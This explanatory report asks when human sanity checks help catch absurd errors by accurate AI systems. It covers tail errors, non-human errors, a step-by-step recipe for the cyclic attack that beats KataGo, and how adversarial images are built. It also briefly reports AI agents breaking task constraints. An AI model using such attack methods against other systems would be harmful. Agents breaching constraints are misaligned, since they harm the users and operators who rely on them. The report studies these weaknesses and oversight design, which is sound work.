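# Absurd AI errors and the case for human sanity checks

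## The argument for keeping a human check on an accurate AI

Human oversight of an AI system means that a person reviews its output and can stop or change it before it takes effect. For example, a radiologist signs off on a scan that software has already read, or an editor checks a machine translation before publication. The traditional reason for this was that the person was the better judge. That is no longer true on a growing number of tasks, so the case for human oversight needs to be re-examined.

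Suppose an AI is wrong on 1% of cases and its human checker on 3%, and their mistakes are unrelated. The AI will be right and the checker wrong on about 2.97% of cases, and the reverse will be true on 0.97%. A checker who overrides the AI (replaces its answer with their own) at every disagreement will therefore do harm about three times as often as they help, which raises the question of why to keep the checker.

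The usual argument for keeping a human check on an accurate AI is that some of its mistakes are so strange that people can catch them without special skill. A clerk who can't price insurance as well as the software can still see that a bicycle policy shouldn't cost a million euros. How far this argument holds is an empirical question, and answering it starts with understanding what accuracy figures measure.

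### What average accuracy leaves out

Average accuracy is the share of all cases that a system gets right, counting every error alike. A tail error is a rare error, often a costly one, that barely moves that share. Take two imaginary systems that set drug doses, each handling 10,000 prescriptions:

| | System A | System B |
|---|---|---|
| Slightly wrong doses, at $100 each | 100 | 98 |
| Thousandfold overdoses, at $1 million each | 0 | 2 |
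| Average accuracy | 99% | 99% |
| Total loss | $10,000 | $2,009,800 |

System B's losses are about 200 times System A's. Removing both overdoses would raise its accuracy from 99% to 99.02%, a change too small for most tests to detect.

*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) makes this complaint about tests of AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with software tools. A success rate counts a harmless formatting slip the same as a deleted file. The paper's safety score is one minus risk, defined in the classical way as the chance that an agent breaks a constraint multiplied by the average severity of the breach. The paper leaves this score out of its overall reliability average, because an agent that behaves safely 99% of the time and does catastrophic harm in the other 1% would look respectable once averaged. Even so, the score somewhat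 understates how much worse the most severe breaches are. The worst breach on its scale counts four times as much as the mildest, whereas an overdose in the table counts 10,000 times as much as a small slip.

Average accuracy also doesn't show where the errors fall. The computer scientist Ricardo Baeza-Yates gives an example in his lecture slides, *The Limitations of Data, ML & Us* (2026). If there are two simple cases for each complex one, a model with 83% accuracy might be right on every simple case and only half of the complex ones. A checker who can tell which cases are complex would know where to look. That skill wouldn't help with an equally accurate model that was wrong equally often on both kinds.

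### Mistakes without warning signs

The best-known explanation of why this matters for oversight is *AI Mistakes Are Very Different from Human Mistakes* (Schneier and Sanders, 2025), an essay in the engineering magazine IEEE Spectrum. Bruce Schneier is a security specialist, and the essay is largely about safeguards. Schneier and Sanders write that human mistakes tend to come at the edge of what a person knows. These mistakes cluster, so one slip in calculus makes another likely, and they become more common with fatigue and distraction. People who make them will often admit that they don't know the subject. Institutions have built their safeguards around these patterns. Casinos rotate dealers because dealers make mistakes if they do the same task for too long. Hospital staff write on the limb before surgery and count the instruments afterwards.

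The two authors argue that large language models (LLMs, the systems behind chatbots) break the pattern. An LLM might be as likely to get a calculus question wrong as to assert that cabbages eat goats, and it will sound equally sure either way. An auditor who finds that a new bookkeeper got the hard entries right can reasonably skip most of the easy ones. But if a machine's errors can fall anywhere, its success on the hard entries is weak evidence about the easy ones. If its tone is always confident, the auditor also can't use tone to decide which entries to check.

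Both halves of this argument need some correction, starting with the claim that AI errors are scattered. *Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on machine learning, warns against treating a model's mistakes as random. They usually go with particular features of the input, sometimes in ways that are not obvious, or fall more heavily on some groups of people than on others. Baeza-Yates likewise calls human errors noisy and AI errors "systematic by design". Errors can follow a strict pattern in the features a model uses and still look scattered to a person who sorts them by school subject. If errors are systematic, though, someone may eventually find the pattern and tell the checkers where to look. A second copy of the same system would also be a poor check, because it would tend to fail on the same inputs.

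The evidence on models' confidence has changed since the essay appeared. Rabanser and colleagues asked 15 models, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, to rate their own confidence after each task. Calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual success, had improved noticeably in the recent models. Discrimination, the degree to which a model gives higher confidence to the tasks it gets right than to those it gets wrong, had not improved reliably. It rose on a benchmark of customer-service tasks but not on one of general research tasks, where some of the newest models did worse. Discrimination matters more for a checker. A model that succeeds on 90% of tasks and reports 90% confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its reports are useless for deciding which tasks to check.

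Schneier and Sanders concede that some of the weirdness is more human than it looks. Small changes in wording can swing an LLM's answer, but pollsters have long known that the same is true of people.

### When is an error non-human?

In 2022, Baeza-Yates and Marina Estévez-Almenzar gave the name "non-human errors" to mistakes that competent people would almost never make on the same input. Baeza-Yates usually illustrates the idea with a classifier that sorted cats and dogs into 37 breeds. It was right 93% of the time and made 241 errors, of which 8 counted as non-human. Correcting all 8 would have raised its average accuracy by about a quarter of a percentage point.

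The label "non-human error" is easy to apply to pets, since hardly anyone mistakes a cat for a dog, but it is harder to apply in medicine. In *Improving Model Safety by Targeted Error Correction*, Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates (2026) count confusing a malignant skin lesion with a benign one as a non-human error, while granting that people may make some of those errors too. In effect, they define the term by severity. This makes sense for engineers who want to reduce harm, but it leaves open whether a human check would help, since a dermatologist's check adds little if dermatologists miss the same melanomas.

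So the term needs a measured human baseline, meaning the error rate of people on the same inputs. Intuition is a bad guide here, because people make absurd mistakes too. The Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC) is a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few example grids of coloured squares and applies it to a new grid. In *H-ARC* (2024), a study of human performance on these puzzles, between 9% and 10% of people's wrong answers copied a grid that was already on the page, most often the one they were supposed to transform. The same mistake from a machine would look like evidence of alien reasoning. *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (2023), which uses puzzles of the same type, offers a more ordinary explanation, which is that people copy the grid or leave it blank when they give up. Many of their other errors were careless slips or near misses by people who had clearly grasped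 the idea, while the machines' errors were harder to categorise. Trick questions for chatbots need a human baseline too, because a fair number of people also give the wrong answer when asked whether to walk or drive to a nearby car wash.

Human baselines can be unreliable. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) notes that researchers long quoted a human error rate of 5.1% on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, until a more careful investigation found very different results. The book says that "human accuracy" is too often just the result of an improvised test on some group of people.

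*A Comparison of Human and Machine Learning Errors in Face Recognition* (Estévez-Almenzar, Baeza-Yates and Castillo, 2025) measured this more carefully. Two face-recognition models judged whether pairs of photographs showed the same person. The study took all 363 pairs that the models jointly got wrong, added 180 that they got right, and had three online participants judge each pair independently of the models. In 126 of the errors, the models had matched two different people. The participants' averaged answer was wrong on only 4.8% of those pairs, so these false matches are close to being errors that only a machine would make.

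People do make the opposite mistake. Participants judged roughly 30% of the same-person pairs to be different people, and they tended to fail on the pairs the models had failed on. The sample included many pairs that the models had missed, so 30% surely overstates how often people make this mistake on ordinary pairs. One system can therefore make non-human errors in one direction and human-like errors in the other.

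### Rare, confident, absurd, costly

Discussion of strange AI mistakes tends to treat these four properties as one, but an error can easily have some without the others. *The valley of medium reliability* (2018), a blog post, describes an Amazon search for a design textbook, with the title slightly wrong, that returned a dubious massage machine as the top result. That error was absurd but harmless, whereas a missed melanoma is harmful without being absurd. Absurd errors are also not always rare, since a badly trained classifier will make them within minutes.

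Each property affects a different part of the checker's job. The rarer the errors, the more good answers a person must read to find one. The system's confidence in its wrong answers determines whether it can flag doubtful cases, so that the person doesn't have to search for them. The harm an error would do determines whether catching it was worth the effort. Absurdity affects how long each check takes. A competent person can recognise a gross error at a glance, while a subtle error looks plausible and takes work or expertise to find. Errors that a human wouldn't make are often gross, but some are subtle. No honest lawyer would invent a court case and cite it, yet a reader may have to search a database to discover that the case does not exist.

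### Two kinds of check

Which kind of human check makes sense depends on whether the AI's errors are gross or subtle. In a sanity check, a person looks quickly at the AI's answer without redoing the task, and may veto it only for a gross error. In a full review, a person redoes the judgement and may replace the AI's answer whenever it differs from their own.

In the drug-dose example, suppose a pharmacist working alone would get 3% of doses slightly wrong but would never prescribe a thousandfold overdose. If the pharmacist fully reviews System A's output and the pharmacist's answer is always used, small errors rise from 100 to about 300. A sanity check costing $1 a prescription would find nothing to veto in System A's output, and its $10,000 cost would double the total bill. For System B, the same check would prevent $2 million of harm, provided the pharmacist notices both overdoses. Full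 review would also stop the overdoses, but it would add about 200 small errors and take much more of the pharmacist's time.

Full review is still useful because it can find subtle errors, which a check for gross errors cannot, and it suits cases where the person knows something the system does not. But the opening arithmetic, in which the checker did harm three times for each time they helped, describes a full reviewer. Someone who vetoes only gross errors will let the system's answer stand in nearly all of those disagreements.

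### Four premises

The argument for a sanity check on an AI that is more accurate than its checker can then be put as four premises:

1. AI systems that beat people on average still make gross errors.
2. They go on making them as average accuracy rises.
3. People recognise these errors cheaply.
4. The losses avoided exceed the cost of checking plus the harm of wrong overrides.

Collecting examples of gross errors is easier than establishing how often they happen in ordinary use, partly because many famous examples come from adversarial inputs, which someone has chosen to make a system fail. A small sticker that makes a vision system mistake a stop sign for a frog proves that the system has a weakness, but it is poor evidence of how often the system fails when nobody is attacking it.

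It is less clear whether the errors will persist. Over 24 months of model releases, Rabanser and colleagues found only small gains in overall reliability, but the newest models broke constraints markedly less often in the customer-service tasks, and severe breaches were rare. One reason to expect some errors to remain is distribution shift, a difference between the cases in a system's training data and those it meets in use. Mohammadi-Seif and Baeza-Yates trained a classifier on a standard set of pet photographs, with the same 37 breeds as before, and tested it on 18,500 pictures from the web. It confused cats with dogs in about 10% of them. Compared with the older example, the overall error rate was about three times as high and the rate of non-human errors about forty times as high. The comparison is loose, since the models may differ and some web pictures may be mislabelled, but it suggests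 that good results on familiar data are weak evidence of how often a system will make rare, absurd errors on other data.

Participants in the face-matching study needed about thirty seconds to judge each pair and earned seven pence for it. This suggests that recognizing a mistake takes little time or money, but the participants judged each pair afresh. A real checker sees the machine's answer first, usually after a long run of correct ones, and is prone to automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without weighing contrary evidence. A pharmacist who has just approved 5,000 correct doses may not look carefully at the next one.

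A human checker will sometimes veto a correct answer because it looks absurd, such as an unusual dose for an unusual patient. Checking everything is also expensive, so designers try to send people only the doubtful cases. Estévez-Almenzar and colleagues estimate that human review of about 10% of the face pairs, starting with those on which the models were least certain, would improve accuracy by 3%. But this method catches only errors made with low confidence. To catch a confident false match, someone must either review every pair or find another way to choose which pairs to review.

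## Superhuman Go programs that lose to a simple trick

Go is a good first test of whether very strong AI systems make gross errors, because playing strength is easy to measure and the best programs have been ahead of people for years. The game should also favour the machine. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) point out in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* that an opponent can only make legal moves, and that because Go is a contest, a program practises against attempts to beat it. Yet since 2022 researchers have known how to beat the strongest public program with a plan that a good amateur can learn.

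### The rules that matter for the trick

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a 19-by-19 grid, and whoever controls more of the board at the end wins. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and when the opponent fills the last one, the whole group comes off the board.

A group that encloses two separate empty points, known as eyes, is "alive". The opponent can never capture it because they would have to fill both eyes at once. A group without two eyes usually has to escape or capture the stones around it. When two such groups hem each other in, they are in a capturing race, and the one that runs out of liberties first is captured.

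### How KataGo chooses a move

KataGo is a free program that David Wu released in 2019, and many professionals study with it. Wu explains its workings in an interview, Go Magic's *David Wu on Building KataGo, the Limits of Go AI*. A neural network takes in a board position and produces a probability for each plausible next move, along with an estimate of how likely each player is to win. KataGo then reads ahead by building a tree of possible continuations. Each step of this search, called a visit, follows one line of play down the tree and adds a new position at the end of it. On its own turns in the tree, KataGo follows the move with the highest score on this formula:

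average win estimate + α × network's probability for the move × √(visits to all moves here) ÷ (1 + visits to this move)

The first term favours moves that have looked good so far, and the second favours moves that the network rates as plausible but the search has barely tried. The constant α sets the balance. When the search ends, KataGo picks a move largely by how many visits each one received. It learned by playing itself millions of times and training the network to predict the search results and the eventual winner.

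The search therefore depends on the network it is supposed to correct. Searching deeper helps when it reaches positions that the network judges correctly, but if the network misjudges a whole class of positions, a deeper search may only collect more wrong estimates.

### Training an opponent against a frozen KataGo

In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2023) trained a program to beat a frozen copy of KataGo. The program learned only from its own moves, because the aim was to exploit KataGo, not imitate it. When it read ahead, it used KataGo's network to predict KataGo's replies. It could run that network on any position but had no access to the network's weights. It started with random play against early, weak versions of KataGo and moved on to stronger ones as it began to win.

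The first attacker won by getting KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This worked only when KataGo did little or no search, and the team stopped it with a hand-written rule about when KataGo may pass. The attacker then lost all 1,000 games against the patched program. The team trained another attacker against that program, and it found a much more serious weakness.

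Players call it the cyclic attack, because it depends on a group of stones that forms a ring. *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*, an explainer published on a discussion forum in early 2023, gives a recipe that goes roughly like this:

1. The attacker makes a small living group inside territory that KataGo controls.
2. KataGo surrounds it, and the surrounding stones join into a ring.
3. The attacker loosely surrounds the ring from outside. These outer stones don't have to be alive, as long as they stop the ring from breaking out.
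4. The attacker starts filling the ring's liberties.
5. KataGo plays elsewhere, often choosing the small, safe moves that are typical of a program with a big lead.
6. The attacker fills the last liberty and takes the whole ring off the board, which usually decides the game.

KataGo had plenty of time to save the ring during steps 4 and 5. Wang and colleagues found that its estimated chance of winning typically stayed above 99% for most of the game and often collapsed only one move before the capture.

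The attacker won 97.3% of 1,000 games against KataGo at 4,096 visits per move, a setting at which the team estimates KataGo is much stronger than the best human players. More search helped KataGo, but the attacker still won 82% of 50 games at a million visits and 72% of 50 games at 10 million. At 10 million visits, KataGo needs over an hour per move on good consumer hardware and searches about 17,000 times as much as the attacker, which used 600 visits.

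Training the attacker took a lot of computing power, about 14% of what had gone into KataGo, but once the trick was known, people could use it without a computer. Kellin Pelrine, a co-author and a strong amateur player, studied the attacker's games and then played unaided. *Human games*, a page on the project's website, records Pelrine winning 14 of 15 games against the strongest KataGo-based program then available on a popular Go server. Pelrine also beat KataGo at 100,000 visits.

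Two other superhuman Go programs share KataGo's weakness. Without retraining, the attacker won 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. These rates are low, but the attacker chose its moves as if it were playing KataGo. Pelrine, who could adapt, won 6 of 9 games against Leela Zero at 4,096 visits.

### Strong on average, weak in the worst case

The attacking program beats KataGo, which beats every professional, but it is bad at Go. Tony Wang, the paper's first author and a novice player, beat it twice, by 65.5 and 36.5 points. The attacker was at some disadvantage because it predicted Wang's moves as though Wang were KataGo, but the team doubts that a better model of Wang would have let it win.

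Rating systems give each player a single number, so they can't represent a loop like this. In a comment under the forum explainer, the research team noted that a player who wins 3.5% of games against the world's top-ranked human would normally rank in the top 250. The attacker won that often against ELF OpenGo, which is stronger than any human, yet the attacker loses to beginners. A rating summarises results against a player's usual opponents. It doesn't measure how the player does against the opponent that suits them least, and KataGo's worst-case strength in this sense was terrible.

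Two results with handicap stones show the size of the gap. The weaker player starts the game with these extra stones on the board. In July 2026 the world's top-ranked player, Shin Jin-seo, took two handicap stones and beat KataGo by two games to one, according to 信報財經新聞's *AI大戰丨圍棋世一逆轉擊敗AI KataGo 奪逾百萬獎金* (2026). Shin had five hours per game and KataGo had 20 seconds per move. In the deciding game, which the report describes as free of fierce fighting, Shin protected an early lead of about 18 points. Pelrine, who is far weaker than Shin, used the ring trick to beat a KataGo-based program after giving it nine handicap stones. The programs and settings differed, so this is only a rough comparison, but a human professional with nine extra stones would be expected to beat any opponent, human or machine.

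### Why a ring confuses the network

Wu offered an explanation in the comments under the forum explainer. KataGo's network was convolutional, so each layer passed information only between neighbouring points on the board. A simple way for such a network to count a group's liberties is to pass a running total from stone to stone in one direction, adding each stone's liberties along the way. This gives the right answer for a line of stones or a branching shape, but on a ring the total can travel all the way round and be added again, so a group with six liberties might register as having twelve or eighteen and look safe.

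Wu tested this by editing positions that KataGo misjudged. When he broke the ring but left the inner group surrounded, the misjudgement went away. Wu was more than 70% confident that the explanation was broadly right, including the claim that large rings are too rare in self-play for the network to learn a better method.

The part about convolutions has held up less well. Tseng and colleagues built a Go program on a vision transformer, a type of network that can directly combine information from any two points on the board. It played at about the level of top humans and won two of three games against professionals, but an attacker retrained against it won 78% of games. Tseng and colleagues therefore suspect that the weakness comes from self-play training, in which a program only plays opponents with the same blind spots.

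### Three defences

The transformer was one of three defences that Tseng and colleagues tested in 2024. One of their conditions for success was that nobody should be able to make the program commit a game-losing blunder that a human wouldn't, which is close to this report's idea of a non-human error.

Wu had already added the first defence to KataGo. From December 2022, 0.08% of its self-play games, and later a few tenths of a percent, started from hand-made positions with rings on the board. This worked very well against the original attacker, but retrained attackers could still beat KataGo. For the second defence, the researchers alternately trained a defender against the latest attacker and an attacker against the latest defender, over nine rounds.

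The table gives the results for ring attacks. The figure for the December 2023 version at 65,536 visits comes from the project's website, *Adversarial policies in Go*. Each defence faced its own specially trained attacker, so the results can't be used to rank the defences.

| Program under attack | Visits per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 4,096 | 97% |
| KataGo, 2022, no defence | 10 million | 72% |
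| KataGo, December 2023, hand-made positions | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023, hand-made positions | 65,536 | 27% |
| KataGo, May 2024, more hand-made positions | 65,536 | 56% |
| Defender after nine rounds of training | 65,536 | 42% |
| Vision transformer | 65,536 | 78% |

The defences did make attacks harder. One attacker, trained with under 5% of the computing power used for the nine-round defender, beat it in 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Defending against a known attack also took relatively little computing power. In the nine-round experiment, finding the attacks took 18 times as much as training against them.

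The programs failed to generalise. Wu gave a reason in a comment on *Beyond the Board*, the researchers' plain-language summary of the 2024 work. Rings vary in size, whether they contain an eye, whether the group inside is alive, how many liberties each side has, and other features, which combine into an enormous number of cases. A person who grasps the idea can handle most of them, but the network seems to need examples of each kind.

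Tseng and colleagues also found a "gift attack", which doesn't involve rings. KataGo plays a move that gives away two stones. It would normally take one stone back, but a rule against repeating an earlier board position forbids it, and the attacker uses the delay to save a group that would otherwise be lost. The attack won 91% of games against the December 2023 version of KataGo at 512 visits, but did worse against deeper search. According to Wu, similar shapes come up fairly often in normal games, where the repetition rule almost never matters, and the network's predictions in these positions don't change when the rule does.

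A hybrid design has had more success, at least against the original attack. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) combined transformer and convolutional layers, which cut the attack's estimated chance of success from 70% to 24% in a test using 24 games from the original attacker. The 2024 experiments suggest that an attacker trained against the hybrid would do better.

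### Where KataGo stands now

In the Go Magic interview, Wu says KataGo now correctly judges the vast majority of the positions it used to get wrong, because it has trained on many more examples. But Wu calls the underlying problem "still unsolved" and expects some configurations with a large enough ring to still defeat the network.

KataGo has also become stronger in general. Its training site lists powerful new networks from March and April 2026, and a major release later in the year switched to transformers. *Transformers are here*, an announcement from the game analysis service AI Sensei, reports fewer misreadings in complicated fights. That is encouraging, but the result is for ordinary games, and the announcement gives no results for ring attacks. The earlier vision transformer shows that changing the type of network is not enough to remove the weakness. Finding out how much of the problem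 is left would require training a new attacker against the new networks.

### Would a human watching KataGo help?

Go supports the first premise of the case for sanity checks, that systems which beat people on average still make gross errors, but it is much weaker evidence that these errors matter in normal use. Professionals and enthusiasts had used KataGo for about three years before a program built to find its weaknesses found this one. Wu estimates that large rings of uncertain safety come up naturally in fewer than 0.1% of games, and that a notable case appears in top professional play only once every few years.

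That limits how much a human watcher could help. Suppose a dangerous ring appears in one game in 1,000 and KataGo loses every time. A perfect watcher would raise its win rate by 0.1 percentage points. A watcher who also interfered in ordinary games, and turned one win in 500 into a loss, would do twice as much harm as good. Since KataGo is far stronger than any available watcher, a full review of its moves would almost certainly make it worse. Someone who stepped in only when a large ring was running short of liberties would do little harm, but would rarely be needed.

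A watcher would help more if opponents knew the trick. If 5% of them used it against the undefended KataGo of 2022, KataGo would lose nearly 5% of its games that way. A watcher who rescued half of those games would add about 2.4 percentage points to its win rate, 24 times the most a watcher could add in ordinary play. The watcher might not need to be very good at Go, since a novice beat the attacking program outright, and Tseng and colleagues say it is easy to teach novices to defend against ring attacks.

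This is an estimate, since people in the experiments played against the programs, not alongside them. A real watcher would probably do worse. KataGo's confidence doesn't drop until it is too late, so the person would have to watch the board itself. The error is also less obvious before someone has explained it, and a watcher in 2021 would not have known what to look for. Wu says that people can also misjudge some ring-shaped groups at first, although they learn quickly.

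Experience with strong programs might even teach the watcher to ignore the danger. A report on Shin's second game, 羊城晚报's *韩国棋手申真谞九段，力克人工智能KataGo！* (2026), remarks that when an AI leaves an unsettled group alone, its opponent can be almost certain that the AI has an answer ready. That inference is sensible in nearly every game, but it fails in a ring attack, where KataGo leaves the group alone even though it has no answer.

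A veto might not be enough either. If KataGo's network rates the ring as safe, its second choice of move will probably leave the ring in danger too. The watcher would have to choose the move that saves the ring, and perhaps several more after it, which goes beyond a sanity check as defined earlier. For a known weakness, a written rule may take less effort than a human watcher, as it did for the passing trick. But rings are much harder to describe in a rule.

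There is little good evidence that adding a human still helps a chess engine, although people often cite human-engine teams as proof that a person can improve a stronger machine. The developers of Stockfish, the leading engine, say it is stronger than any human even on old or low-end hardware. That makes a useful human contribution harder to imagine but doesn't rule one out.

One better-documented case is a famous whole-board Go problem from an 18th-century Japanese collection. In it, a string of more than a dozen stones looks ready for capture but can't safely be taken yet. Programs trained on ordinary games all failed at it, according to *Updates and a New Run*, a post on the blog of the trading firm Jane Street. Wu trained KataGo on this one position for a week, and it produced some new moves. Volunteers then continued the training and used their own analysis to look for flaws in the moves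 it found. For a while, Wu says, people and program together did a little better than either alone. The people involved already knew that the position was difficult for machines, and they spent months on it.

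## Image classifiers that mislabel what people see at a glance

An image classifier assigns a picture a label from a fixed list. Some of its mistakes look absurd, and unlike KataGo's, they happen on ordinary inputs that no opponent set up. Researchers can estimate how common gross errors are because they have reviewed many of these mistakes by hand and tested people on the same pictures.

### The mistakes left on ImageNet

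ImageNet sorts its labelled photographs into 1,000 categories. By 2022 the best classifiers matched the official label about 90% of the time. This score understates their accuracy, because about a fifth of the photographs show things from more than one category and the official label names only one.

*When does dough become a bagel?* (Vasudevan, Caine and colleagues, 2022) examined the mistakes a large classifier, ViT-3B, made on nearly 20,000 ImageNet photographs for which experts had drawn up longer lists of acceptable labels. The classifier scored 96.3%, and a panel of five people reviewed all 676 apparent mistakes to identify the real ones.

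In 298 of the 676 cases (44%), the panel decided that the classifier was right, that the picture was unclear or that the official label was faulty. The paper's title comes from a photograph of an unbaked bagel, which was labelled "dough" but which the classifier called a bagel. In another case, the classifier called a yellow car with no obvious taxi markings a taxi. The panel confirmed that it was a taxi only after identifying the city from a bridge in the background and searching for pictures of that city's taxis.

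That left 378 real mistakes. The panel rated 155 of them, about 40%, as "major", meaning that a person who understood the categories would find them obviously wrong. For example, the classifier labeled pieces of dough as a jigsaw puzzle. The rest were minor, such as confusing a kuvasz with a Great Pyrenees, which are both large white dogs. The major mistakes occurred on just under 1% of the photographs.

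ViT-3B made these errors even though it scored slightly higher than the best human labeller on the same 1,000 photographs (97.8% against 97.4%). The human did better on objects (99.0% against 98.1%) but worse on plants and animals, where the categories include many similar species and breeds. Like the Go results, this supports the first premise of the case for sanity checks.

The panel, though, saw the classifier's answer next to the accepted labels, which makes a mistake easier to call obvious. Nobody rated the human labeller's mistakes for severity in the same way, so the study doesn't show how many gross errors a tired person would make over 20,000 photographs.

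A more accurate classifier, Greedy Soups, made 249 real mistakes. About 89 of them (36%) were major, down from 155 major mistakes before. The share of mistakes that were major didn't change by a statistically significant amount, so major mistakes seem to have fallen roughly in line with the others.

The team also made a test set, ImageNet-M, of 68 photographs on which at least three of four strong classifiers made a major mistake. ViT-3B got none of them right by construction, and Greedy Soups got 19. A newer classifier that wasn't used to choose the photographs got 42. Part of that improvement comes from the selection, since any other classifier will tend to do better than the ones whose failures make up the set.

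If a person reviewed ViT-3B's labels to veto only the absurd ones, they would meet a gross error about once in every 120 photographs. If they also vetoed 1% of the correct labels by mistake, they would lose more than 170 correct labels to catch at most 155 gross errors. The yellow taxi shows how a sensible person could veto a correct label. The check might still be worthwhile if gross errors did much more harm than wrong vetoes, but the person would have to be very reluctant to veto.

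### Do people and machines fail on the same pictures?

A person can correct a classifier only on pictures that the person gets right. Accuracy alone doesn't show how many of the classifier's mistakes a person would catch. Two observers who are each right 90% of the time might fail on the same pictures or on completely different ones.

Geirhos, Meding and Wichmann (2020), in *Beyond accuracy*, proposed a measure called error consistency. It starts with the observed overlap, the share of pictures on which both observers are right or both are wrong. Two accurate observers will overlap a lot by luck, so the measure subtracts the overlap that their accuracies alone would produce. If the observers are right with probabilities p₁ and p₂ and their mistakes are unrelated, the expected overlap is:

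expected overlap = p₁ × p₂ + (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂)

Error consistency is then Cohen's kappa (κ), a statistic that social scientists use to measure agreement between raters:

κ = (observed overlap − expected overlap) ÷ (1 − expected overlap)

A κ of 1 means that the observers fail on exactly the same pictures. A κ of 0 means that they share no more failures than chance would produce, and a negative κ means that they share fewer. Here is an invented example with 100 pictures:

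| | Person right | Person wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 76 | 14 |
| Model wrong | 4 | 6 |

Of 100 pictures, the model is right on 90 and the person on 80. Both are right on 76 and both are wrong on 6, so the observed overlap is 0.82. The overlap expected by chance is 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2 = 0.74. That gives κ = (0.82 − 0.74) ÷ (1 − 0.74), or about 0.31.

A human check can catch only 4 of the model's 10 mistakes, because the person gets the other 6 wrong too. If their mistakes were unrelated and each one's accuracy stayed the same, the person could catch 8. So at any given level of accuracy, the person can catch more of the model's mistakes when κ is lower.

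κ has an important limit, which is that it counts only whether an answer is right. If a model calls a blurred cat a teapot and a person calls it a fox, κ treats this as agreement, although only the model's answer is absurd.

In the 2020 experiments, people saw each picture for a fifth of a second and sorted it into one of 16 categories. Geirhos and colleagues compared them with 16 convolutional networks, the type KataGo used. On line drawings, and on pictures that combined the shape of one object with the texture of another, κ between networks and people was close to zero, meaning their errors overlapped about as much as chance would predict. The networks agreed with one another even more than people agreed with one another. A second convolutional network would therefore have been a worse check on the first than an equally accurate person.

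Classifiers have improved a lot since then, but their mistakes are still not very similar to people's. For *LAION-C*, Li, Klein and colleagues (2025) invented six artificial distortions that are unlikely to appear in training data. One rebuilds the picture as a mosaic of other pictures, and another covers it with stickers. The best of 19 people classified 55% of the distorted pictures correctly, and the best model 67%. The paper reports κ, a measure of agreement between models and people, as 0.15 to 0.45 beside its chart but 0 to 0.4 in its main text. Both ranges indicate modest agreement, and the invented example above would be fairly typical.

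*Do Machines Fail Like Humans?* (Xu, Dickens and colleagues, March 2026) puts these numbers in context by measuring how far people agree with each other. It reanalysed an earlier set of distorted pictures, grouping them by how hard people found them. People's errors matched each other more closely than they matched almost any model's. Models trained on both pictures and text came closest to people overall. Vision transformers, which are often more accurate than convolutional networks, had the least human-like errors on mildly distorted pictures. The study covers models such as CLIP and BLIP, which are older and simpler than current chatbots.

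Xu and colleagues also measured whether observers who were both wrong chose the same wrong label. On mildly distorted pictures, several models agreed with people almost as much as people agreed with each other. A slightly blurred picture can apparently mislead a person and a machine in the same way, so a human checker would be unlikely to notice the error.

These results suggest that a person could add something to a classifier, but they provide little evidence about gross errors because most of the pictures were hard for people. When stickers hide 90% of an object, a person can't tell whether the label is absurd, so a human sanity check can't catch the classifier's mistakes on those pictures.

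### Texture and background

One common explanation for strange labels is that classifiers rely on cues that usually go with an object but don't define it, the best-known being texture. People recognise objects mainly by shape, while convolutional networks rely more on surface patterns. Shape and texture agree in most photographs, since cat-shaped things usually have cat fur. Researchers separate the two by making pictures in which they conflict, such as the outline of a cat filled with elephant skin. Vision transformers depend less on texture than convolutional networks do, which may explain why their errors stayed closer to people's on badly distorted pictures in a study by Xu and colleagues.

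Background is another such cue. Vasudevan and colleagues traced some of ViT-3B's major mistakes to the training pictures that the network treated as most similar. It labelled one photograph "dishwasher" when there was no dishwasher in it. Eight of the ten most similar training pictures showed piles of dishes with no machine in view, although they presumably carried that label. ViT-3B also called a hammer standing upright outdoors a shovel, and all ten of the most similar training pictures showed shovels standing upright outdoors.

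Using the background often helps a classifier. Li and colleagues think it is probably how some models beat people on the sticker pictures, where they could name objects that were almost completely hidden. Relying on the background can therefore raise average accuracy while also causing the occasional absurd error. Training a classifier to ignore backgrounds would remove some gross errors but might also make it less accurate when the object is hard to see.

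The panel attributed only 14% of ViT-3B's real mistakes on ImageNet to spurious cues of this kind. Another 78% were confusions between similar things, some involving an object that isn't among ImageNet's categories, such as a chinchilla that the classifier called a hamster. The panel found no pair of categories that accounted for many of the mistakes. Most confused pairs turned up only once or twice, so more training pictures for a few troublesome categories wouldn't have fixed much.

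### Changes too small to notice

Adversarial images are the most extreme examples of this sensitivity. To a computer, a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels is a list of about 150,000 numbers. Someone with access to a network can calculate whether slightly raising or lowering each number would increase the score of a chosen wrong label, then change every number slightly in the direction that does. If each change adds 0.0001 to the score, together they add about 15. The picture looks the same to a person, but the network may now give it a completely different label with high confidence.

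These changes can slightly influence people too. In experiments that Vijay Veerabadran and colleagues published in Nature Communications in 2023, people saw two copies of a photograph. The researchers had altered one so that a network would label it, for example, a cat, and the other so that the network would label it something else. When asked which copy looked more like a cat, people chose the one altered to be labeled a cat somewhat more often than chance, although neither looked like a cat. The effect is too weak to make people mislabel the photograph.

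A human sanity check is good at catching the errors that adversarial images cause, if the checker sees the picture as well as the label.

### Ordinary scenes and altered animals

Most of the evidence so far concerns programs that only assign labels. Newer vision-language models take pictures and text together and answer in sentences, and they make far fewer strange mistakes on ordinary pictures.

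Murlidaran and Eckstein (2026), in *Evolution of Accuracy and Visual-Cognitive Errors*, compared nine such models from 2017 to 2025, the latest being GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3. The models described 100 everyday photographs and 100 film stills of complicated social situations, and the researchers scored each description by how close its meaning was to that of the best human description. For a still of a boy getting an injection, the 2017 model mentioned a boy in a baseball hat and a man, while a 2024 model described the injection and the boy's reaction. On both sets of pictures, the models from GPT-4 onwards were close to the best human descriptions.

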